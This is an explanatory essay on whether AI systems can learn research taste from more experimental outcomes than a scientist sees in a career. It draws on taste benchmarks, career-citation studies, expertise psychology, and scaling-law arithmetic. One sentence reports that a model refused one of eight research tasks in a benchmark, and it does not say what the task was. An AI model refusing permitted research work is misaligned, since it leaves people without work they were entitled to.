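# Can AI learn research taste from more outcomes than any human career provides?

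## What research taste is and what the argument says

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended decisions in research, such as which problem to take up, which experiment to run next, and whether an odd result is worth pursuing. There are no set rules for these decisions, and researchers mostly think people learn to make them well over years of watching projects succeed and fail. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples, are now trying to measure this judgment in AI systems and teach it to them. Some of them expect AI systems to end up with better taste than people, partly because a scientist sees only a few projects through to a result each year, while an AI system could learn from the records of millions of experiments. Most of the evidence on the question comes from machine learning itself, where many experiments are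 cheap, leave digital records and produce a numerical result.

### A decision with no answer to look up

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a small project that illustrates such a decision. A researcher has a pool of about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and picks 500 million of them. A small language model, a program that learns to predict the next token of a text, learns from that selection alone. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The researcher has 40 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip used for this work, and may use them for any trial runs that seem useful.

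The pool contains news articles and encyclopedia entries, but also navigation menus, cookie notices, spam and machine-translated pages. It has about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. If each of the nine languages gets an equal share of the selection, about 55.5 million tokens, the model has to train on the whole Zulu pool more than four and a half times. It might keep learning Zulu from the repeats, or it might only memorise the pages. Removing the junk looks sensible for Chinese, where there is plenty of text to choose from, but it would shrink a Zulu pool that is already too small. A hard language might also need more than an equal share. The researcher can test any of these ideas, but every test uses GPU time and nobody has published the answers, so deciding what to test first takes research taste.

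In Jaffe and Sherburn's worked example, the researcher begins with the plainest option, with equal shares, no filtering, and every setting at its default. That run is unlikely to win, but it gives all later runs a reference point, and its nine error figures show which languages are doing badly. A novice might have started with an elaborate filter, got a middling score, and had no way of telling whether the filter had helped.

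### Choosing the mountain and climbing it

Researchers differ on how much "research taste" covers. *Research Taste Exercises*, an informal note by the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah (2021), uses it to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. In that sense, the multilingual project requires almost no taste, because the problem is already given. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) adopts a wider meaning from the researcher Neel Nanda, which covers all the decisions in a project that have no obvious way to a right answer. These include choosing the problem, deciding which anomaly to chase, working out which experiment would separate two explanations, and knowing when to give up.

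Other definitions fall between the two. Jaffe and Sherburn say research taste includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Olah. It defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term scientific impact, and estimates that impact from citations.

How broadly we define research taste affects how much experience there is to learn from. An experiment within a project gives results in hours or days. It can take months or years to find out whether a problem was a good choice, which is why Olah thinks researchers get so little feedback on those choices. It therefore helps to distinguish tactical taste, which is judgment about the next experiment within a project, from strategic taste, which is judgment about which problem or direction to pursue. Mahajan and colleagues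 compare strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it. In the Zulu example, a researcher uses tactical taste to decide whether to repeat the text, and strategic taste to decide whether to spend a year on selecting text for small multilingual models instead of collecting more Zulu text.

There is a case for calling both kinds of judgment "taste", because both draw on knowledge of how a field's methods behave. A researcher who improves at one may therefore well improve at the other. If so, practice on thousands of small decisions would improve the large ones too. Otherwise, an AI system could become excellent at carrying out projects but stay mediocre at choosing them.

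### What better taste buys

Machine learning experiments use compute, or processor time, and an AI system that writes code quickly doesn't make a badly chosen experiment informative. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure taste in compute. Their compute multiplier is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute a model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 20 GPU hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2, and using the model gives the same result in half the time on the same hardware. Buying a second GPU instead would let a laboratory run two experiments at once, but faster progress on one GPU allows more rounds of learning from one result before choosing the next experiment.

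Forecasters of AI progress are interested in research taste because it affects how much automated research can achieve. *AI 2027*, in a passage quoted by Mahajan and colleagues, warns that returns to automated AI research will diminish sharply unless the choice of experiments improves, because hardware and waiting time would limit progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate at which they had measured taste improving into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes, among other things, that the parts of taste they did not measure improve just as fast. It still shows that such forecasts depend heavily on how fast taste improves, which forecasters had to guess until recently.

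### How a machine learns from outcomes

Training a model means showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, so that its output comes closer to the right one. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training that adapts a trained model to a particular task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, for instance, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas. Each pair was labelled with the idea that had done better in published tests, which made it a very small lesson in taste.

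Learners differ in sample efficiency, which is how much they improve per example seen. A prior is what a learner believes before seeing the examples, and a good one can make a learner look very quick. In the Zulu problem, someone with a fair idea of how many times a model can train on the same text before it stops improving may need only one run to find the answer, while someone without that idea might need twenty.

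### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument that AI can acquire better taste than people goes like this:

1. People learn research taste from seeing how research choices turn out.
2. One person sees few such outcomes in a career.
3. Developers can train an AI system on far more.
4. The larger number outweighs any advantage people have in learning from each outcome.
5. The lessons apply to the research choices that matter.

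If all five hold, enough training on research outcomes should give an AI system better taste than any scientist.

Talent surely contributes to research taste, but so does experience. If talent were nearly everything, extra examples would do little for anyone, and the advice that experienced researchers give to beginners would make no sense. Olah suggests asking a mentor to rate a list of one's ideas, and watching what happens when other people try ideas one has also had. He grants that such feedback is worse than carrying out the idea, but there can be orders of magnitude more of it. This advice to graduate students follows the same reasoning as the argument about AI, which is to accept a poorer signal in exchange for much more of it.

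A dataset can contain far more labelled examples of research outcomes than any human education. Tong and colleagues built a set of 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and labelled the paper in each pair that had more citations. A person who studied one pair every ten minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need sixty years to get through them. However, citations are a crude measure of a good idea, and the labels don't show why one paper was cited more than the other.

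An AI system that learns less than a person from each outcome can still learn more overall if it sees enough outcomes. Suppose a person sees n outcomes and gains an amount h from each, while an AI system sees N outcomes and gains a from each. The system learns more in total when N × a is greater than n × h, or equivalently when N/n is greater than h/a. If people learn a thousand times as much per outcome, the system needs more than a thousand times as many outcomes. This comparison favors the AI system because it assumes that lessons simply add up, when in fact a system learns less from the hundredth run of nearly the same experiment than from the first. "Millions of experiments" gives only N, so it can't settle the question without estimates of n, h and a.

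Most experiments that leave a convenient record are small and quick, because people can run many of them. The decisions with the most at stake include how to set up a training run near the largest compute budget of its time and which line of research to start. Examples of these decisions are scarce for everyone, including the AI system. The argument therefore works only if lessons from small experiments apply to large ones, and lessons about experiments apply to choosing problems.

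The argument also depends on all five of its premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

### Other routes to the same ability

The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it fails. An AI system might choose better experiments than people do by observing many more of them, by learning more from each one, or by deliberating long enough over each choice to make up for weak taste. These routes can combine. The five premises rely on the number of observations, and they allow for an AI system that learns less from each example than a person does.

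In principle, an AI system could observe more research outcomes than a person does in a whole career. Developers could let it run its own experiments or train it on the logs that laboratories already keep. Copies of the system can also run in parallel and pool what they observe, whereas people have to put their experience into words and lose much of it in the process. But comparing the system with one human career may overstate its advantage, because the people in a laboratory have together seen far more than any one of them has, even if much of it stays in their heads. A system trained on the laboratory's logs might outperform each of its scientists and still know less than they do together.

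Learning more from each example looks like the less promising route for now, because standard training methods seem to need far more examples than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the other route, deliberation, by not letting Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the running experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions before the results came in and listing the conditions under which it would abandon a run. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the same model at its ordinary maximum effort, but cost 53 per cent more. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true gain.

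A model that beats experts at choosing experiments is therefore weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the leading laboratories may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste. In that case, the improvement they measured would be a by-product of models improving generally, and would be little evidence of what a model could learn from a million logged experiments.

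### Could, will and already does

Claims that AI can surpass human taste vary in strength, and writers easily slide between them. The most cautious is that AI could do so, which Wen and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis. They suggest that language models can predict research outcomes better than experts because they can acquire the necessary intuition "more efficiently by consuming countless research papers". This is the argument from numbers, since "efficiently" refers to how many papers a model can get through and does not imply that it learns more from each one than a person would. Their fine-tuned model later beat a panel of experts in a small test. Despite their confident title, Tong and colleagues conclude only that their results suggest AI can learn scientific taste, which is a weaker claim than that it can surpass people. They want AI to learn taste because human taste is scarce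 and usually confined to a few fields.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Patel bases this on different grounds, namely how quickly AI has gone through open problems in mathematics and signs that it is already accelerating work inside the laboratories. Patel also holds that progress in AI owes a lot to persistence and to connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and that a system can do both without being able to ask profound new questions. If so, strategic taste is less of an obstacle than it seems, and AI research could speed up greatly whether or not any system acquires it.

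The best evidence that AI already has better taste concerns tactics. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a compute multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt at each task, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result covers seven of the eight tasks, because the model refused to do the other one. The organisers had fixed every problem in advance, so the tests didn't measure how well the model chooses problems. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

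*IdeaTaste* (2026) complicates the conclusion that AI has the tactics of research but lacks the strategy. AI agents read the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers that people in the area published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. This suggests that the agents differ from people more in the approach, the supposedly tactical part. But a proposal that resembles human work isn't necessarily good. An agent that chooses the same problems as everyone else has shown that it knows where the field is going, which may or may not be where it should go.

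Other results are less flattering. Mahajan and colleagues asked the leading models of late 2025, which are now a year old, to predict which papers on one topic would gather citations fastest, and found them all about equally bad at it. More recently, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research to measure how often a model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent agreement among the researchers themselves. The gap suggests that the model's judgment did not yet match theirs. The test could not have shown a model to have better judgment than the researchers, because every disagreement with them lowered its score.

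## How many outcomes a scientist learns from

The argument's second premise, that one person sees few research outcomes in a career, depends on what counts as an outcome. A machine-learning researcher who finishes three projects in a year may launch thousands of training runs for them. The same researcher will also read a couple of hundred papers and watch colleagues finish other projects. Over a career, the largest of these counts is several thousand times the smallest.

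### Ninety projects

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah estimates that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. A reasonable working figure is that one scientist learns from 90 finished projects, assuming three a year over a 30-year career. Two a year would give 60, and five would give 150.

Publication records suggest that this estimate is generous. *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines* (Huang, Gates and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed the careers of 1.5 million scientists who stopped publishing between 1955 and 2010. Men had published 13.2 papers on average and women 9.6, both at a rate of about 1.3 a year. The totals are low because most careers are short, averaging 11.0 years between first and last paper for men and 9.3 for women. A scientist who kept publishing 1.3 papers a year for 30 years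 would publish about 40.

Papers and projects don't match exactly. A failed project often leaves no paper, although the researcher may have learned a lot from it, and a co-author may have had no say in choosing the problem. A career total of 90 outcomes allows for 50 unpublished projects in addition to the 40 papers.

### Hundreds of thousands of runs

The count is much higher if each experiment is counted separately. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) examines the logs of a project that produced a program for analysing sentences and won a best-paper award at a leading conference. Over 172 days, its developers ran 123 small grid searches, in which a computer trains one model for each combination of a few settings, such as the model's size and how quickly it learns. The searches included 4,789 training jobs, ranging from crashes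 after three minutes to runs of nine days.

The same half-year of work can be counted as one outcome, as 123 searches or as 4,789 jobs. At that pace, 30 years would give about 7,800 searches or 300,000 jobs. The number of searches is closer to the number of research choices, because a researcher makes a choice when setting up a search and then mostly looks at which combination performed best, rather than studying every result.

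This matters for the comparison with AI, because "millions of experiments" usually means single runs. A log of a million runs looks 11,000 times as large as a career of 90 projects. But at 4,789 runs per project, a million runs would come from about 209 projects, which is little more than two careers. One prize-winning project is a weak basis for this conversion, and many projects need far fewer runs. An AI system could also train on all 4,789 results, most of which a person would barely glance at. Still, much of the 11,000-to-one advantage comes from counting runs for the AI and projects for the person.

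### Other people's work

Scientists also learn from other people's projects. There is no good count of how many they follow closely, so any figure is a guess. A scientist who knows what ten colleagues expected from their projects and how those projects turned out would see another 30 outcomes a year, or 900 over 30 years.

Reading is easier to count. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019) surveyed about 600 researchers around the world, who reported reading an average of 19.9 articles a month, or 239 a year and about 7,200 in 30 years. The median was 10 a month, so a typical researcher would read about half as many. About a third of the readings were rereadings. Computer scientists averaged 16.8 articles a month.

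*Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015), an earlier survey of faculty at five American universities, found a similar average of 20.66 articles a month, counting only those read beyond the abstract. Scientists and social scientists averaged 150 articles a year in 1977, 281 in 2005 and 264 in 2012. Tenopir and colleagues suggest that academics may be reaching the limit of what they can take in. The averages from both surveys are rough because they relied on people's memories, and fewer than 8 per cent of the American faculty replied.

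| Unit | Outcomes a year | Outcomes in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Finished projects | 3 | 90 |
| Projects of ten close colleagues | 30 | 900 |
| Papers read | 239 | about 7,200 |
| Grid searches | about 260 | about 7,800 |
| Single training jobs | about 10,000 | about 300,000 |

The larger totals count outcomes that each teach less. Someone who finishes a project knows why they chose it, what they expected and what went wrong. A paper mostly describes a choice that worked, and a training run may add only one number to a table. The premise that AI can learn from more outcomes than a human career provides holds well for finished projects. It also holds for reading, since Tong and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers, a hundred times as many as the papers a scientist reads in a career. It is weakest for single runs, at least in machine learning.

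### Borrowed outcomes

Much of the advice on developing taste is about getting outcomes from outside one's own projects. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests having a mentor rate one's ideas and watching others try them. These exercises can supply many outcomes, because a researcher who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.

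Neel Nanda compares doing research to slow reinforcement learning, and a mentor's advice to the labelled data used in supervised learning. A model in supervised learning is given the right answer with each example, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to act first and then gets a reward, which may come late and doesn't show which action led to it. Nanda recommends that students predict a mentor's answer before asking for it and, when they are wrong, find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they had missed.

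A student who gets a mentor's opinion on ten ideas a week, 50 weeks a year, collects 500 opinions a year, compared with three outcomes from their own projects. Over a five-year doctorate, that makes 2,500 opinions. But they are second-hand, based on the mentor's own 90 or so projects and whatever the mentor's teachers passed on. A student can use them to catch up with the mentor quickly, but will have trouble learning from them where the mentor is wrong.

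The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy raises this problem in a comment that Olah reproduces. Szegedy blames most of his research errors on listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and says most of his best work began as ideas that everyone called useless or hopeless. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed. Olah also says a researcher's taste depends heavily on their collaborators and advisers. If ten colleagues all chose their projects on the same assumptions, watching them probably teaches less than the figure of 900 suggests.

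### Do scientists get better at it?

If people learn taste from outcomes, scientists should choose better as their outcomes accumulate. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of improvement in the careers of 2,887 physicists. Each had published at least ten papers in the Physical Review journals over at least 20 years, with at least one every five years. The researchers counted each paper's citations in the ten years after publication and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

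Physicists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. To see why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers while keeping the dates. The shuffled careers had the same peak as the real ones, so changes in how many papers people published were enough to explain the peak. They call this the random-impact rule and found that it also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics. Their examples include Frank Wilczek, who won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn, who won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

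They then fitted a simple model:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper has after ten years. The project's potential, p, is a matter of luck, with the same odds for everyone. Q is a multiplier specific to each scientist that stays constant throughout a career. The researchers tested whether Q is stable by estimating it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each. For 95 per cent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

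Good taste could exist and differ between scientists, although the model, read literally, implies that no scientist picks more promising projects than any other. The data contain only c, and the researchers estimate Q from a scientist's average citations (on a logarithmic scale), so someone who consistently picked excellent problems would get a high Q. The finding that Q stays the same over a career is harder to reconcile with the view that taste grows with experience.

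A sample of nearly 3,000 careers would clearly show even a fairly small improvement. If, with equal luck, papers from the second half of a career drew 20 per cent more citations than papers from the first half, the top paper would fall in the second half about 60 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation from the spread of citations in the model.

Citations, however, are a poor measure of judgment. They depend on how well people carry out a project as well as how well they choose it, and an older scientist with better taste may have less time for the work. A physicist who leaves a crowded topic for an important but neglected one may lose citations even though the choice was good. If an adviser chose the problem for a student's first paper, the paper's success reflects the adviser's experience. The rule still held when Sinatra and colleagues counted only single-author papers, but an adviser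 can suggest a problem without being listed as an author. On the other hand, well-known scientists probably attract citations by name alone, which should favour late papers and makes the lack of a rise more surprising.

Later studies qualify the rule, but they don't show scientists steadily improving. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that people's best works tend to cluster in a single streak that starts at a random point in their sequence of works. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024), which uses data on more than 100,000 scientists, finds that isolated hits occur evenly throughout careers, while runs of consecutive hits are more common near the beginning and end. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms the rule for scientists in general but finds an exception among university faculty in the years around tenure,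 when their incentives change. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) measures how innovative papers are instead of how often others cite them, and finds that innovation peaks earlier than chance would predict.

Ninety slow and noisy outcomes may be too few to improve anyone's choice of problems. If so, an AI system with far more outcomes might learn what people can't. Or perhaps nobody can foresee which research problems will prove fruitful, however many outcomes they have seen, in which case more data wouldn't help an AI system either. Citation records are consistent with both explanations.

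### When experience teaches

Psychologists have studied the same question in other professions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of experts such as firefighters. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment has to contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably related to what happens next, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

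Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, and experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. The amount of practice needed varies widely. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples, but by one estimate chess masters learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over 10,000 hours of practice.

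Tactical taste in machine learning comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, because a researcher may run several searches a week and see the results within days. Strategic taste doesn't, because its 90 outcomes arrive slowly and are hard to interpret. A project can fail because the idea was bad, the code had a bug or the money ran out. Scientists also get no result for the ideas they reject, unless somebody else tries them.

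Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, if an eminent scientist backs a research direction, students and funding may follow, and the papers will collect citations even if another direction would have been better. An AI system trained on those citations would learn the same mistake, and more examples wouldn't correct it.

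People can also be experts in one part of their job and not in another. Auditors, for example, may judge hard figures well but do much worse with signs of fraud. People's confidence is not a reliable guide to which of their judgments are sound. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with genuine expertise, compiled by the psychologist James Shanteau, that includes physicists and mathematicians, but that doesn't show that they are good at choosing problems. A scientist could have excellent tactical taste and mediocre strategic taste and feel equally sure of both.

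The most encouraging evidence for AI comes from cases where the available cues predict outcomes only weakly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to statistical methods being better at finding weak cues and applying them consistently, whereas people give different answers to the same case on different days. A system trained on many research outcomes could have the same advantage wherever results are partly predictable but too noisy to learn from 90 examples.

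Such methods have their own requirements, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and stable conditions. Choosing the next training run often meets these requirements, but a decision to open a new line of research has few similar cases to learn from, and any major discovery can make them a poor guide.

### One career or a whole field

To judge whether AI could choose better than scientists do together, we should compare its training data with the outcomes they see together, not with the 90 projects of one career. A laboratory of 20 people, each with three outcomes a year, sees 90 in eighteen months, and a field of 1,000 people sees 90,000 in 30 years. The 1.5 million careers that Huang and colleagues examined include roughly 15 to 20 million papers, counting a joint paper once for each of its authors in the sample. An AI system trained on a million research outcomes would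 have learned from far more than any person, but not from more than scientists have together.

No scientist can draw on all of that experience, because much of it is never written down and nobody has time to read everything their field publishes. When scientists retire, they take most of what they know with them, and their successors need years to build up their own knowledge.

Working together for a long time doesn't solve the problem either. *Team careers in science* (2024) finds that persistent collaborations generally have more impact in the first half of their shared careers than in the second. The teams may have run out of new ideas even as their judgment improved, but again any benefit from experience is not visible in their citations.

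Copies of an AI model can share much more. A developer can collect every copy's records, train a new version on all of them, and replace every copy with that version. If 1,000 copies each finish three projects a year, they produce 3,000 outcomes, or 90 every eleven days. A thousand scientists would produce as many, but each would know only three of them firsthand. The copies don't benefit from each other's results until the developer retrains the model or gives them another way to share them, and the new version may not learn everything in the records.

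The projects also need hardware. The sentence-analysis project that Strubell and colleagues examined kept about 60 GPUs busy for six months, so running 1,000 projects like it at once would take about 60,000 GPUs. Adding copies also doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome that takes two years.

A field has an advantage over identical copies of a model because its members disagree. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah advises researchers to look for neighbouring schools with different taste and work out the strongest case for their views. When rival schools pursue different directions, one may turn out to be right even if most of the field was wrong, and other researchers can then follow it. A thousand copies of one model are likely to have similar preferences and may all choose the same wrong direction. Developers could make the copies disagree more by training them on different records, but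 the copies would then no longer share all their experience.

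## Why people can learn from few examples

Learning whether a project succeeded or failed provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A scientist who learned only this from each of 90 projects would get at most 90 bits from a whole career, less than a computer normally uses to store twelve letters of text. People who have good judgment by the end of such a career must have learned more from each project than whether it succeeded, or started with a lot of relevant knowledge. Most probably did both. The more people gain in these ways, the more outcomes an AI system needs to catch up.

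### What a post-mortem adds

A well-documented failure in machine learning shows how much one outcome can teach. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find out how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. They used three methods, and the third gave a different answer from the other two. An experiment log might record this in a single line.

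Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) worked out why the third method had disagreed with the other two in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the results of about 240 of the models from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original program had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The same fault explained why the original paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed the diagnosis. With the fault corrected, the three methods agreed.

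A researcher who reads this learns that the method was sound and that a fitting program can stop too early and still produce a plausible answer. They may also become suspicious of margins of error that are too narrow for the amount of data. These lessons apply to projects unrelated to language models. The researcher would not have learned any of them from a thousand more log entries recording that method three disagreed.

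Post-mortems can also mislead, because people are good at finding a story that fits a failure. More detail isn't always better for a model, either. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement), a report by Zhang Yaqi, describes a September 2026 podcast in which Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed why reinforcement learning works so well. He said that a model trained to imitate worked solutions has to match every token, so a lot of noise drowns out what matters, while reinforcement learning passes on a single clean bit, whether the answer was right. A person reading a long post-mortem can pick out the one sentence that matters, but a model trained to reproduce the document has to learn all of it.

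### What a prior is worth

Knowledge that people have before a project starts can replace a surprising amount of data. Suppose two researchers want to know how often a certain kind of project succeeds, and the true rate is 0.3. Statisticians often describe a belief about such a rate as Beta(a, b), which roughly means that the learner acts as if they had already seen a successes and b failures. After s successes in n trials, their estimate of the rate is:

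(a + s) / (a + b + n)

The first researcher starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The second starts with Beta(6,14), which has a mean of 0.3 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier projects. Both then see 3 successes in 10 projects. The first now estimates the rate at 4/12, or 0.33, and the second at 9/30, or 0.30.

The estimates are close only because these ten trials happened to match the true rate. Another ten might contain one success or six. Over many repetitions, the first researcher's typical error is about 0.125 and the second's is about 0.048. The first would need about 87 trials to be as accurate as the second is after 10. At three projects a year, the 77 additional trials that the prior makes unnecessary would take nearly 26 years.

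A wrong prior slows learning. Suppose both researchers see 7 successes in 10 trials. The first then estimates the success rate at 0.67 and the second at 0.43. The second researcher's caution is reasonable if the prior is right, because with a true rate of 0.3, seven or more successes in 10 trials would be luck, with a chance of about 1 in 100. But if the true rate is 0.7 and successes keep coming at that rate, the second researcher needs 220 trials, or 73 years, to reach the estimate the first reached after 10 trials. A student who adopts a mentor's beliefs takes the same risk, which is one way to read Szegedy's complaint about listening to respected mentors.

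A good prior also gives a smaller relative advantage as data accumulates. In this example, the researcher without the prior needs 8.7 times as many trials to match the accuracy the other reaches after 10, about 1.5 times as many to match it after 90, and only 4 per cent more to match it after 1,000. If people's only advantage were better priors, a large enough dataset would nearly eliminate it. An advantage in explaining each outcome would last longer, because it applies to every new example. However, research involves thousands of separate questions, and for most of them anyone has only a handful of trials, so priors probably stay valuable for longer than the arithmetic for a single success rate suggests.

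### Where people get their priors

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, distinguish two ways of learning. A learner can look for features that tend to go with a certain answer, or build a model of what causes what and use it to explain the examples. They think people learn mainly in the second way. A causal model covers cases the learner has never seen, because the learner can use it to imagine what would happen if something changed.

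Some of this knowledge appears very early. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the character wants something, and quickly infers which objects are good and which are bad. Lake and colleagues suggest that people also learn fast because they build new ideas out of parts they already know, and because having learned similar tasks helps them learn new ones.

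An experiment with a video game shows how much people depend on what they already know. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then altered it so that players' usual assumptions no longer helped, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and disguising which surfaces a player could stand on. Masking the main visual cues together raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves. An AI agent that learned a smaller version of the game from scratch did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never used them.

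So the number of examples a person needs is, by itself, weak evidence of how well they learn. The players in the altered game had the same brains as before, but their priors no longer fitted the task. When Lake and colleagues wrote in 2016, most neural networks started each task with almost no prior knowledge. Today's language models start with a great deal, but they needed an enormous amount of text to acquire it.

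### Two hundred million words against trillions

In June 2026 Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI systems are poor learners. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens sees 50,000 times as many as the person does, and one trained on 200 trillion sees a million times as many. Patel describes the difference as close to a millionfold, which is near the top of that range.

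Patel finds similar gaps in driving and robotics. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience count as training. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one.

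Models also need many examples to learn a new skill after their main training. According to Patel, developers hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers, grading rules and explanations of their reasoning. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. This part of the comparison is the most relevant to research taste, because a model would also learn taste from research outcomes after its main training.

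### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models do learn more from each token, and the human brain is larger than current models by a rough measure. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, a model twenty times larger would match the brain. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, named after their model Chinchilla, gives an estimate of how much data this would save:

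L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average prediction error on text, P is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the amount of text grows. Because the terms are added together, a bigger model can't remove the error that comes from having too little text.

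The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to P × D. With a fixed budget, the error is lowest when a 1 per cent increase in model size would help exactly as much as a 1 per cent increase in text. In the formula, this happens when:

α × A/P^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term vanishes, and the developer can reduce the text from D to a smaller amount, D′, until the data term alone is as large as both terms were before:

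B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving is a factor of 8.5 with the original paper's rounded values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and 7.1 with the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.3478 and 0.3658. Patel gives "a factor of ~10". A model twenty times larger, about the size of the brain by this measure, would save a factor of only about 4.

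These figures assume that the original model had the best balance of size and text for its compute budget. Developers often train a smaller model on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Adding parameters helps such a model more. If it was trained on ten times the optimal amount of text for its size, infinite parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 29. At a hundred times the optimal amount, the factor would be about 180, which is still far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap.

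The formula has held up reasonably well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended split of compute between model size and training data was robust to various changes in the original analysis. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that researchers still widely use the fitting procedure, although its starting values are chosen by rules of thumb. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to an infinite model is an extreme extrapolation. The formula also predicts how well a model guesses the next token, which may not track research judgment closely.

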